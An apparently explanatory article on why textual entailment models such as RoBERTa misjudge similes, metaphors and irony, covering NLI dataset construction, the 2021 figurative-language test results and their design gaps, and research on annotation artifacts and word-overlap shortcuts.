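# Why textual entailment models misjudge similes, metaphors and irony

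## What is textual entailment, and what makes a figurative sentence hard for it?

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The hypothesis follows if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept it. For example, "John bought a novel yesterday" entails that John bought a book, but not that he enjoyed it. Researchers also call the task natural language inference, which is why many dataset names include "NLI".

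Recognising textual entailment is useful because many practical tasks depend on it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first public competition on it, gave an example in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). To answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?", a program must recognise that a sentence about a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" implies that Peugeot manufactures cars. Programs now do this well on plain descriptive sentences. They have had more trouble with figurative sentences, where a speaker means something other than the ordinary sense of the words, and researchers disagree about why.

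### The definition and the labels

The 2005 organisers left formal logic aside because they wanted a rule that ordinary annotators could apply. Under their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. Annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair true, although in theory he could have died of his wounds in 1994. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* similarly says that a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

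This is much looser than logical consequence, as Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment*. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" entails that some died, although the sentence would still be strictly true if everybody had lived. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails that there are Algerians in France, for any reader who knows where Paris is. But they also thought "most likely true" was too weak a requirement. Someone who enters a raffle with a million tickets most likely lost, yet nobody would say that entering entails losing. They instead required that a typical reader be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just its high probability. Under either definition, a metaphor can entail its intended meaning, because the test is what a reader may conclude, not what the words strictly guarantee.

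Modern datasets use three labels. A hypothesis is an entailment if it is definitely correct given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise. Many tests merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, not-entailment, as the *GLUE* (2018) benchmark does for its two-way tasks. If the three labels are equally common, a program that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time. After the merger, a program that always answers "not-entailment" is right about two thirds of the time. Researchers call the score from always giving the most common label the majority baseline, and a two-way score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

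### Where the training pairs came from

Most entailment models learned the task from two large collections, SNLI and MNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe the first in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They built its 570,152 sentence pairs by paying about 2,500 online workers to write sentences. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote a new caption to fit each of three labels: definitely true of the picture, possibly true, and definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. Counting the original writer's label, at least three of the five annotators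 agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

SNLI's use of photo captions solved a problem in earlier datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, which annotators couldn't know. They could assume it when both sentences described a single photograph. Bowman and colleagues also liked the captions for being "relatively literal scene descriptions", so SNLI's literalness was intentional.

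SNLI's reliance on captions was also a limitation, because captions describe visible scenes and rarely include sentences about belief, time or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the method with premises from ten kinds of American English, among them fiction, telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and the magazine *Slate*. Their 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs, which make up MNLI. Its premises are longer than SNLI's, at 22 words on average against 14, and harder. The strongest of the three models they trained scored about 72% on MNLI, while the same design reached 86.7% on SNLI.

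Workers on SNLI and MNLI were told to use only the text and "what you know about the world". But the entailed sentence had to be definitely correct, not just "very probable", which probably encouraged safe restatements. Implied entailments are those a reader would accept although the premise does not state them. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at 9.33% in SNLI and 3.68% in MNLI.

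MNLI contains some figurative sentences because it draws on sources such as magazines and novels. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) picked out several in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*. In one, a *Slate* writer compares praise from a stranger to "a glass of water served at a restaurant", which people drink warily, if at all, for fear that it is tainted. The hypothesis is "Praise from someone you do not know can be taken lightly." To see that it follows, a reader has to infer that people distrust a stranger's praise as they distrust the water. Another premise, from a telephone call, includes the phrase "bang-up job", meaning an excellent one. Williams and colleagues did not mark such sentences as figurative, so the training data doesn't distinguish them from the hundreds of thousands of others.

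### How a language model becomes an entailment model

An entailment model usually starts life as a general language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern with a network that they trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a huge quantity of ordinary text and trained the network to predict them. It needed no human labels for this. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses the labelled pairs:

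1. A program joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two sentences.
2. The network converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens in both sentences. The vector for a verb in the premise can therefore affect the vector for a verb in the hypothesis.
3. The vector for the front marker, C, goes into one new layer with a weight matrix W, which has a row for each label. The probabilities of the labels are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax is a function that turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.
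4. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label.

In the larger BERT model, the vector C has 1,024 numbers, so a new layer for three labels has 3,072 weights, compared with about 340 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning changes all of these weights, but the pretrained network already encodes a great deal about English. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same method with two small layers instead of one.

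RoBERTa is the strongest model that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried on figurative sentences. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but trained it for longer and raised the pretraining text from 16 to 160 gigabytes by adding news, web pages that Reddit users had shared, and story-like text. After fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa labelled 90.2% of the development pairs correctly, against 86.6% for the larger version of BERT. That much news and fiction must contain many figures of speech. But the model is trained on far fewer figurative sentences paired with a label that depends on reading them correctly, and those labels come without reasons.

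### The figures of speech

A simile openly compares two unlike things, usually with "like" or "as". Linguists call the thing under discussion the topic, the thing it resembles the vehicle, and the quality they share the property. In "Love is like a unicorn", love is the topic and the unicorn is the vehicle. The listener has to infer the property, rarity.

A metaphor applies a word from one area of life directly to another, without the "like" of a simile. Conventional metaphors are so familiar that readers rarely notice them, as when oil prices "clung near their highest levels". Few readers picture a fire when they read "sudden fame kindled her ego". A novel metaphor is one that most readers have not met before. Chakrabarty and colleagues call such metaphors "unconventional" and give the example of a night sky that "flurried with the massive bombardment". The difference is one of degree and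 depends on how settled the usage is in everyday speech.

In verbal irony, the speaker means roughly the opposite of the literal words. Someone who writes "Made $174 this month" and then talks about a yacht means that the pay is bad. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning can't be worked out from its parts, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". A reader must either know the phrase already or guess its meaning from the context.

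### Pragmatic inference and world knowledge

Explanations of why models fail on figurative sentences often cite pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means from what they say, the situation and shared expectations. In the standard account, which the philosopher H. P. Grice gave in the 1970s, people in conversation expect one another to be cooperative, which means truthful, relevant, clear, and as informative as the occasion requires. Suppose a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver concludes that it is, because the reply would otherwise be pointless. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature. Speakers can withdraw an implicature without contradicting themselves ("but it's closed on Sundays"), which they cannot do with a logical consequence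 of what they said.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry lists metaphor and irony among the familiar examples of implicature. On Grice's account, the speaker says something so blatantly untrue that the listener cannot take it for a lie or a mistake. The listener still assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and so looks for something else the speaker could have meant.

World knowledge covers the facts about objects, people and cultures that a sentence leaves out, such as that Paris is in France or that ripe tomatoes are red. Literal pairs need it too, but figurative pairs tend to need it about both the thing described and the thing it is compared to.

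### One pair, step by step

Chakrabarty and colleagues drew some of their test pairs from an earlier project in which experts rewrote literal sentences as metaphors by changing the verb. One expert turned "The tax cut will help the economy" into "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". Take the metaphor as the premise and the literal sentence as the hypothesis. A careful reader might get from one to the other like this:

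1. Line the sentences up. The subject, object and tense are the same and only the verb differs, so the question shrinks to whether fertilizing an economy amounts to helping it. This takes grammar and word meaning.
2. Recall the ordinary sense of "fertilize", which is to put nutrients into soil. This is word meaning again, and so far it has no bearing on the hypothesis.
3. Notice that the ordinary sense cannot apply. An economy is not a field, and nobody can spread a tax cut on one. This is world knowledge.
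4. Guess at the speaker's intention. The speaker surely knows all this too and is presumably trying to make sense, so the word must be standing in for something else. Without this step a reader would stop here and call the pair neutral.
5. Bring to mind what fertilizer does. It makes crops grow, which is why farmers buy it. It also smells and gets into rivers. This is world knowledge.
6. Decide which of these effects the speaker had in mind. Economies grow too, and politicians defend tax cuts as a route to growth, so growth is a far better guess than smell. This is again a judgement about intention, though it leans on knowledge of politics.
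7. Return to word meaning. To make something grow, where growth is welcome, is to help it. The hypothesis follows.

Nobody goes through these steps consciously, and a conventional metaphor doesn't require most of them. Hardly anyone has to work out "boost the economy", because the figurative sense is now one of the verb's senses. A novel metaphor requires all of steps three to six, which take the most effort.

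Irony can remove this entailment. If an opponent of the tax cut lists three earlier cuts that failed and adds, "But sure, this one will fertilize the economy", the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, although the metaphor is still about growth. Korman and colleagues give a simpler example. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, but not when it follows a sentence in which Bill is late because he forgot, once again, to set his alarm. Added context can therefore remove a textual entailment, whereas in logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A model that judges an ironic sentence without its context may lack the one clue that a human reader would have used.

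A program could also get the tax-cut pair right without any of these steps. Six of the seven words are the same in both sentences, so answering "entailment" whenever two sentences look alike would give the correct label.

### The first proposals

The idea of testing metaphor through textual entailment dates from 2008. The organisers of the early entailment challenges had tried to keep metaphors out of their data, but a few slipped through. In *Metaphor in Textual Entailment*, Agerri (2008) found that existing systems mostly did worse on these and proposed including metaphors deliberately. Agerri, Barnden and colleagues (2008) made a similar proposal in *Textual Entailment as an Evaluation Framework for Metaphor Resolution*.

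Agerri's case was partly practical. Asking a program what a metaphor means is too open a question, since a good metaphor has many possible readings and somebody has to decide which is correct. Asking whether a particular hypothesis follows is much narrower. One premise from the 2005 data was that GPS "was incubated in the mind of Ivan Getting", and it is easy to agree that Getting therefore invented GPS. If the hypothesis is changed to "Ivan Getting accidentally invented the GPS", the answer becomes no, because incubation suggests slow and deliberate care. Small changes to the hypothesis can thus test how much of a metaphor's meaning a system has captured.

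Agerri also saw that a wrong label doesn't show whether the system mishandled the metaphor or lacked some background knowledge. For the tax-cut pair, a mistake at step three, four, five or six could produce the same wrong label. Agerri thought the obvious remedy, isolating the metaphor from the knowledge it depends on, usually leads to artificial examples.

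## How well did models trained on MNLI judge similes, metaphors and irony?

Agerri had only a handful of metaphors to work with in 2008. In 2021, Chakrabarty and colleagues built a much larger test of 12,576 pairs from similes, metaphors and ironic tweets, and ran three models trained on MNLI on it. One of the team, Adam Poliak, had already helped convert 13 existing datasets into entailment pairs, a procedure called recasting, for *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018). But the only figurative material in that collection was puns, and models only had to judge whether a sentence contained one.

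Chakrabarty and colleagues recast five datasets made for other purposes, mostly to build programs that write, detect or translate figurative language. Those original purposes affect what the scores can mean.

### Building the simile and metaphor pairs

The similes come from Chakrabarty, Muresan and Peng (2020), *Generating similes effortlessly like a Pro*. They had trained a program to turn plain sentences into similes and needed human similes to compare with its output. They collected literal sentences from a Reddit forum for short fiction, keeping only those that ended in an adjective or adverb, because the last word then usually names the property that a simile has to convey. They drew 150 of these at random, and two literary experts, a creative writing student and a novelist studying comparative literature, each wrote a simile for every sentence. For example, a basement that "looked dangerously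 claustrophobic" became one that "looked like a freight elevator".

Chakrabarty and colleagues made 300 entailment pairs by using each simile as the premise and the original literal sentence as the hypothesis. They then made 300 not-entailment pairs by replacing the key word of the hypothesis with its antonym. For example, "Hitler skittered off like an enthusiastic sloth" entails "Hitler skittered off slowly", so they changed "slowly" to "fast" to get a not-entailment pair. They swapped the words by hand because automatic swaps from a dictionary often produce ungrammatical sentences.

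They built the metaphor pairs in the same way, using metaphors from *MERMAID* (Chakrabarty, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). For that paper, a poet and a novelist each replaced the verb in 150 literal sentences with a metaphorical one, as in the tax cut that will "fertilize" the economy. The sentences came from Reddit fiction and poetry forums and from an older metaphor dataset. The final set has 307 entailment pairs and 306 not-entailment pairs, slightly more than 300 metaphors should yield.

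The antonym swaps are useful because they catch a program that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences look alike. The version with the antonym shares just as many words with the premise, so such a program would accept it too and score only about 50% over the whole set.

The labels are uncertain because nobody independently checked that readers would infer each literal sentence from its simile or metaphor. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that agreement between annotators does not apply, since the experts were writing sentences, not assigning labels. But the team then recast those sentences as entailment pairs, which gave them labels. When crowd workers in the simile project rated how well each comparison conveyed the intended property, one expert's similes averaged about 3.7 out of 5, which is decent but well short of unanimous approval. Some entailment pairs look doubtful, such as "The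 bus bolted down the road" paired with "The bus paced down the road".

The metaphor project used a classifier to pick out literal sentences from Reddit, and that classifier was right about 75% of the time when tested on verbs. Some hypotheses that were meant to be literal are therefore figurative. One describes a night sky "doused" with a bombardment.

The swaps also limit how fine a distinction the pairs can test. Nearly every wrong hypothesis is the opposite of the right one, so a model needs only a rough sense of what a figure of speech means. "Hitler skittered off nervously" is an exception, because the simile leaves it open and a careful reader would call it neutral. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided writing neutral hypotheses for a reasonable reason, which is that changing single words to produce them can easily make a sentence ungrammatical or incoherent. Still, subtler changes to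 the hypothesis, of the kind Agerri proposed, would have been a harder test.

### Building the irony pairs

Nine tenths of the 12,576 pairs concern irony, and these are split across three sets. Two sets cover what an ironic tweet means, and the third covers whether a tweet is ironic.

In *Sarcasm SIGN*, Peled and Reichart (2017) set out to translate sarcasm into plain English. They collected 3,000 tweets tagged #sarcasm and hired five comedy writers and five literary paraphrasers to restate them without sarcasm, with five versions of each tweet. For example, "What a great way to end my night" became "Such a bad ending to my night" and "Not a good way to end the night". The writers were told to leave a tweet unchanged if they saw no sarcasm in it.

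Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, ran a similar exercise with 1,000 ironic tweets and 184 crowd workers, who had to rewrite every tweet they were given. One worker changed a tweet about a British politician from "Ed Davey is such a passionate, inspiring speaker" to "Ed Davey is a boring, uninspiring speaker". A second group of workers rejected about 5% of the 5,000 rewrites as wrong or low quality, leaving 4,762.

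In both sets, the tweet is the premise and the rewrite is the hypothesis. Chakrabarty and colleagues labelled all 4,762 pairs with crowd-written rewrites as not-entailment. For SIGN, where some rewrites do not reverse the tweet, they labelled a random 2,000 pairs themselves and found 133 entailments. A crowd worker's plain version of an ironic tweet counts as not entailed because it conflicts with the tweet's literal words, whereas an expert's plain version of a simile counts as entailed.

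The figure of 133 is a little odd. Ghosh and colleagues examined 500 SIGN pairs and found that 79, or about 16%, were copies of the tweet. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 would contain more than 300 copies, and a sentence ordinarily entails itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not explain how they treated copies. They may have dropped them before sampling, or decided that some sarcastic tweets do not entail their own wording.

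The set for ironic intent comes from *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018), a competition for programs that detect irony. The organisers collected 3,000 tweets containing #irony, #sarcasm or #not, which three linguistics students sorted into 2,396 ironic and 604 non-ironic ones. The organisers then added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same users to balance the classes, and deleted the three hashtags. Before scoring, they dropped test tweets that nobody could judge without more context.

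Chakrabarty and colleagues turned these tweets into pairs using a template based on the one that Poliak and colleagues had used for puns. The premise is a person's name followed by "tweeted that" and the tweet, and the hypothesis is the same name followed by "was ironic". For example, the premise might be "Maria tweeted that I just love when you test my patience!!" and the hypothesis "Maria was ironic". The names come from US census data and don't affect the correct answer.

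This is irony detection rewritten as an entailment problem. Only the name in the hypothesis changes, so the label depends on the tweet alone. The hypothesis also doesn't always fit the ironic tweets. Of the 2,396, 401 describe ironic situations, such as "Event technology session is having Internet problems." The person who wrote that was sincerely reporting an irony, so "was ironic" is a strange description of them.

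### The three models

The models differ mainly in how closely they can compare the two sentences. The simplest uses averaged word vectors. It replaces each word with a ready-made list of 300 numbers that reflects how the word is used in general, averages the lists over the premise, and does the same for the hypothesis. A linear classifier then works from the two averages. If p is the average for the premise and h the average for the hypothesis, the score for label k is

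aₖ · p + bₖ · h + cₖ

where training sets the weights aₖ, bₖ and cₖ, and the model picks the label with the highest score. The premise and the hypothesis contribute separate terms, so nothing in the formula measures whether they agree. Changing "slowly" to "fast" in a given hypothesis shifts the scores by the same amount whether the premise is about a sloth or a racehorse. Averaging also discards word order.

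InferSent runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions, which preserves some information about word order, and compresses the sentence into one vector. In the version Poliak and colleagues describe, a small network then takes both vectors, their difference and their product. The difference and product indicate how similar the sentences are overall. Because InferSent compresses the sentences before comparing them, it can't match a particular verb in one with a particular verb in the other.

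RoBERTa-large's vector for each token depends on every token in both sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues used an existing copy that had been fine-tuned on MNLI. None of the three models was trained on the figurative pairs. Contradiction and neutral answers both count as not-entailment.

### The scores

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent and the majority baseline for each set. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not report the baselines, but they can be calculated from the label counts.

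| Test set | Entailment pairs | Not-entailment pairs | Majority baseline | Averaged vectors | InferSent | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similes | 300 | 300 | 50.00 | 51.17 | 55.01 | 85.47 |
| Metaphors | 307 | 306 | 50.08 | 54.81 | 65.75 | 88.09 |
| Ironic meaning, crowd rewrites | 0 | 4,762 | 100.00 | 86.37 | 71.62 | 94.76 |
| Ironic meaning, SIGN | 133 | 1,867 | 93.35 | 71.50 | 68.84 | 93.42 |
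| Ironic intent | 2,212 | 2,389 | 51.92 | 61.72 | 11.72 | 52.81 |

RoBERTa scores highest on ironic meaning, but those scores are the least informative in the table. The crowd set contains no entailments, so a program that always answered "not-entailment" would score 100%. RoBERTa's 94.76% means that it wrongly labeled about 250 of the 4,762 pairs as entailments. The high score shows that the model usually rejects these hypotheses, but not whether it does so for good reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that antonyms and negation in the rewrites were enough to prompt the rejection.

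On SIGN, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.42%, which is 0.07 of a percentage point, or one or two pairs in 2,000, above always answering "not entailment". This small margin doesn't show whether RoBERTa could tell the two kinds of pair apart. If it rejected SIGN's 1,867 not-entailment pairs at the same rate as the crowd's pairs, 94.76%, it would have got about 1,769 of them right. To reach 93.42% overall, it would also have had to recognise about 99 of the 133 entailments, or three quarters, which would mean it distinguished the two kinds rather well. But a model that rejected practically every pair would have almost the same accuracy. Chakrabarty and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and without separate scores for the two labels, we can't tell which RoBERTa did.

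The simile and metaphor scores are more informative, because always giving the same answer gets only half of those pairs right. RoBERTa made about 87 mistakes on the 600 simile pairs and 73 on the 613 metaphor pairs. Averaged vectors did no better than chance on similes, as expected, because that method cannot relate the hypothesis to the premise. InferSent did little better on similes but got about 66% of the metaphor pairs right.

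These results are respectable for RoBERTa, and hard to reconcile with a flat claim that it does not understand figurative language. But each simile appears twice, once with the right meaning and once with its opposite, and a reader who understood the simile would get both right. By that stricter standard, RoBERTa handled between 71% and 85% of the 300 similes correctly. The lower figure assumes that its 87 mistakes all fell on different similes, leaving 213 correct, and the higher assumes that they fell in pairs on the same similes, leaving about 256. The same calculation gives between 76% and 88% for metaphors.

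The 2.6-point gap between similes and metaphors is too small to show that similes are harder. With 600 pairs, sampling error alone could move a score by nearly three points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because about four pairs were built from each literal sentence, and a model that misjudges one of them is likely to misjudge the others.

On ironic intent, RoBERTa scored 52.81%, barely above the 51.92% baseline of always giving the same answer. It also did worse than averaged vectors, which is hard to explain if the dataset measures understanding of irony. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the template caused the poor result, because "Maria was ironic" is unlike the hypotheses in MNLI.

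Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent on MNLI, where it scored 70.22%, and then tested it on other datasets recast as templated pairs. It scored 56.04% on puns and 56.50% on whether a reviewer liked a product, against a baseline of 50% for each. After further training on the pun pairs, it reached 92.48% on puns. The pun sentences evidently contained the information the model needed, but it had not learned to connect that information with a hypothesis like "Kim heard a pun". RoBERTa's near-baseline score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model registers irony. It may only show that MNLI does not prepare a model for this type of question.

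### InferSent's 11.72%

InferSent's score on ironic intent is the strangest in the table, and an odd template cannot explain a score this low. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the score stands out, mention the template again, and leave further analysis for future work.

The two classes are nearly equal in size, so a model that couldn't tell which tweets were ironic would score between 48% and 52%, whatever mixture of answers it gave. InferSent got only 11.72% right, or about 539 pairs, so it must have rejected "was ironic" for at least 1,673 of the ironic tweets and accepted it for at least 1,850 of the others. To do that, it must have distinguished the two kinds of tweet very well but consistently given the wrong answers. Reversing its answers would give a score of about 88%.

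That score would be remarkable. Van Hee and colleagues report that the best systems in the competition where these tweets originated reached accuracies between 73.5% and 79.7%, after training on thousands of labelled tweets. Those systems were tested on 784 held-out tweets, so the comparison is rough, but InferSent had no training on irony, and it is hard to believe that it separated the classes better than systems designed to do so. Most of the non-ironic tweets came from a separate collection, so a surface difference between the two groups could in principle have produced the pattern, but the competing systems could have exploited the same difference.

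A scoring error seems more likely. The program that compared InferSent's answers with the labels may have mixed up the label codes for this one set. The score may also have been miscopied, since the averaged-vector model scored 61.72% on the same set, exactly 50 points higher, though that could well be a coincidence. None of the MNLI-trained InferSent scores that Poliak and colleagues reported on recast data falls below 45%, which also suggests that 11.72% is not a normal score for this kind of model on an unfamiliar template. Until somebody reruns the experiment, the figure is best left out of any argument about irony.

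### Gaps in the design

None of these scores shows that figurative wording caused the mistakes. To test that, Chakrabarty and colleagues would have needed a matched set of literal pairs. For example, they could have replaced the metaphor in the premise with an ordinary paraphrase of "The tax cut will help the economy", such as "The tax cut will benefit the economy", and kept the same two hypotheses. If RoBERTa scored 98% on such pairs, its 88% on metaphors would mean that metaphorical wording lowered its score substantially, whereas a score of 89% would mean the wording hardly mattered. RoBERTa's 90.2% on MNLI can't serve as the literal baseline, because MNLI has different sentences, three labels instead of two, and many neutral pairs.

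A second missing control is a model that receives only the hypothesis. Hand-made swaps can produce odd sentences, such as "The smell of smoke took off on the delinquent", which looks wrong even without the premise. Poliak and colleagues had used this control three years earlier. On puns, their hypothesis-only model scored 60.59%, higher than the 56.04% scored by the InferSent model, which received both sentences. Without this control, it is unclear how much of RoBERTa's 85% or 88% came from relating the literal sentence to the figurative one. A human score on the same pairs would also have helped, given the doubtful labels.

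Chakrabarty and colleagues based their account of the causes on reading RoBERTa's mistakes. They noticed that it often failed on similes that depend on knowledge of the physical and visual world, on unconventional metaphors, and on ironic tweets whose rewrites went beyond an antonym or a negation. These observations are useful, but a list of errors can mislead unless someone also checks the correct answers. If a third of the metaphors in the set are unconventional, about a third of the mistakes on metaphors will involve them even if they are no harder for RoBERTa than the rest. The study doesn't give the error rate for each kind of example, which is needed to tell whether some are harder than others.

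The 2021 team could have used existing programs to measure how often RoBERTa failed on each irony strategy. Ghosh and colleagues had written programs that sort the rewrites by strategy, such as antonym, negation or a change from question to statement. On the most common strategies, the programs scored around 90% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Two members of the 2021 team, Debanjan Ghosh and Smaranda Muresan, had worked on that project. Similes and metaphors would have needed more work, because someone would have had to rate each one for familiarity, or for the knowledge it requires, without knowing how RoBERTa had answered.

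Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa captures some aspects of figurative language but fails when the interpretation requires world knowledge and pragmatic inference. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that such models "might not sufficiently capture" figurative language. If the stronger conclusion is right, RoBERTa should do well on figurative pairs that need neither world knowledge nor pragmatic inference, and badly on literal pairs that need either. The 2021 data cannot test this, because the team did not sort the figurative pairs by what they require and included no literal pairs.

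## Were the models relying on shared words, antonyms and negation?

In 2018, researchers found that a program can often pick the right entailment label without working out whether the hypothesis follows. It can guess some labels from the hypothesis alone, and others from how many words the two sentences share. Such shortcuts could have raised RoBERTa's scores in the 2021 test where they gave the right answer, and lowered them where they didn't. Either way, the scores would be weak evidence of how well RoBERTa handles similes, metaphors or irony.

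### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, on only the hypotheses and labels of SNLI and MNLI. Without the premises, it should have scored near the majority baseline, about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MNLI.

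The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that left clues to the correct labels. To write a false sentence quickly, a worker can add "no" or "nobody", or say that the people in the picture are asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. For a sentence that might be true, workers often added a reason or a purpose. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts and suspected that the workers' instructions had caused some of them. SNLI's sample true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

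Adam Poliak, later of the 2021 team, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a version of InferSent that received only the hypothesis. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and it beat the majority baseline on six of the ten. To find the words responsible, they calculated for each word w and label l

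p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of the hypotheses containing w that carry the label l. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word should score about a third for each. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, because all 52 hypotheses that contained it were contradictions, and "sleeping" scored 0.88.

On one dataset, the clue seemed to be bad grammar. Its makers had produced false hypotheses by automatically replacing words, which gave sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 and found that 88% of the hypotheses the model correctly accepted were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly rejected.

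A clue in the data does not prove that full models use it, so Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had not. They then tested three strong models that received both sentences, and the best scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. That is probably right, but the easy pairs may also be easier for reasons other than artifacts. Knowing that a dog is an animal is a real part of entailment, and they point out that removing the easy pairs would remove that kind of inference as well.

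RoBERTa never trained on the figurative pairs, so only shortcuts it had learned from MNLI could have carried over to them. The clearest of these is treating negation in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main clues to contradiction for a model given only SNLI's hypotheses.

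### Counting shared words

The second shortcut is a crude comparison of the two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They tested this rule and two narrower versions. The subsequence rule accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent rule accepts any that is a complete grammatical unit of it, such as a clause.

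Training on MNLI rewards a model for following all three rules. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that fit each rule and those that break it. Each rule is a special case of the one before it, so the first row of the table includes the pairs in the second, which include those in the third.

| Rule | Example where the rule fails | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that break it | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
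|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

Even the 261 exceptions do little to correct the first rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first.

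The last two columns come from HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built to detect models that use these rules. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. For each rule, half the templates produce pairs where the rule gives the right label, and half produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. They chose the vocabulary so that every noun could sensibly go with every verb, which kept models from rejecting a hypothesis just because it was implausible. HANS has two labels, entailment and not-entailment, so guessing gets 50%.

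The test used the smaller version of BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it labelled almost every pair as entailment. It misjudged every pair in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The three older models did no better overall.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. The 95 crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they weren't following an overlap rule. BERT's errors are nearly all on non-entailed pairs.

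McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects after pretraining, so it had the relevant knowledge but had not learned from MNLI how to apply it to entailment. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the 392,702 in MNLI and retrained, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS. Some of this improvement came from memorising templates. When they held back certain sentence types in follow-up runs, BERT handled some of them and failed completely on others.

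### How far this applies to RoBERTa

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT models with similar MNLI scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller BERT still scored 9.5% on those pairs after standard training, compared with 84.6% on MNLI.

RoBERTa-large, the model in the figurative tests, is less prone to this error but still makes it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained it on MNLI, and it scored 77.1% on HANS as a whole. If it accepted nearly all the entailed half, as BERT did, it must have got only about 54% of the non-entailed half right. They traced the improvement to the few training pairs that share many words but are not entailed. When they deleted the non-entailed pairs with the most shared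 words from MNLI, most models fell to about 50% on HANS, while deleting the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Long fine-tuning also helped. They made 20 passes through the data, but accuracy on MNLI itself levels off after about three, so a researcher who stops there may end up with a model that relies more on overlap.

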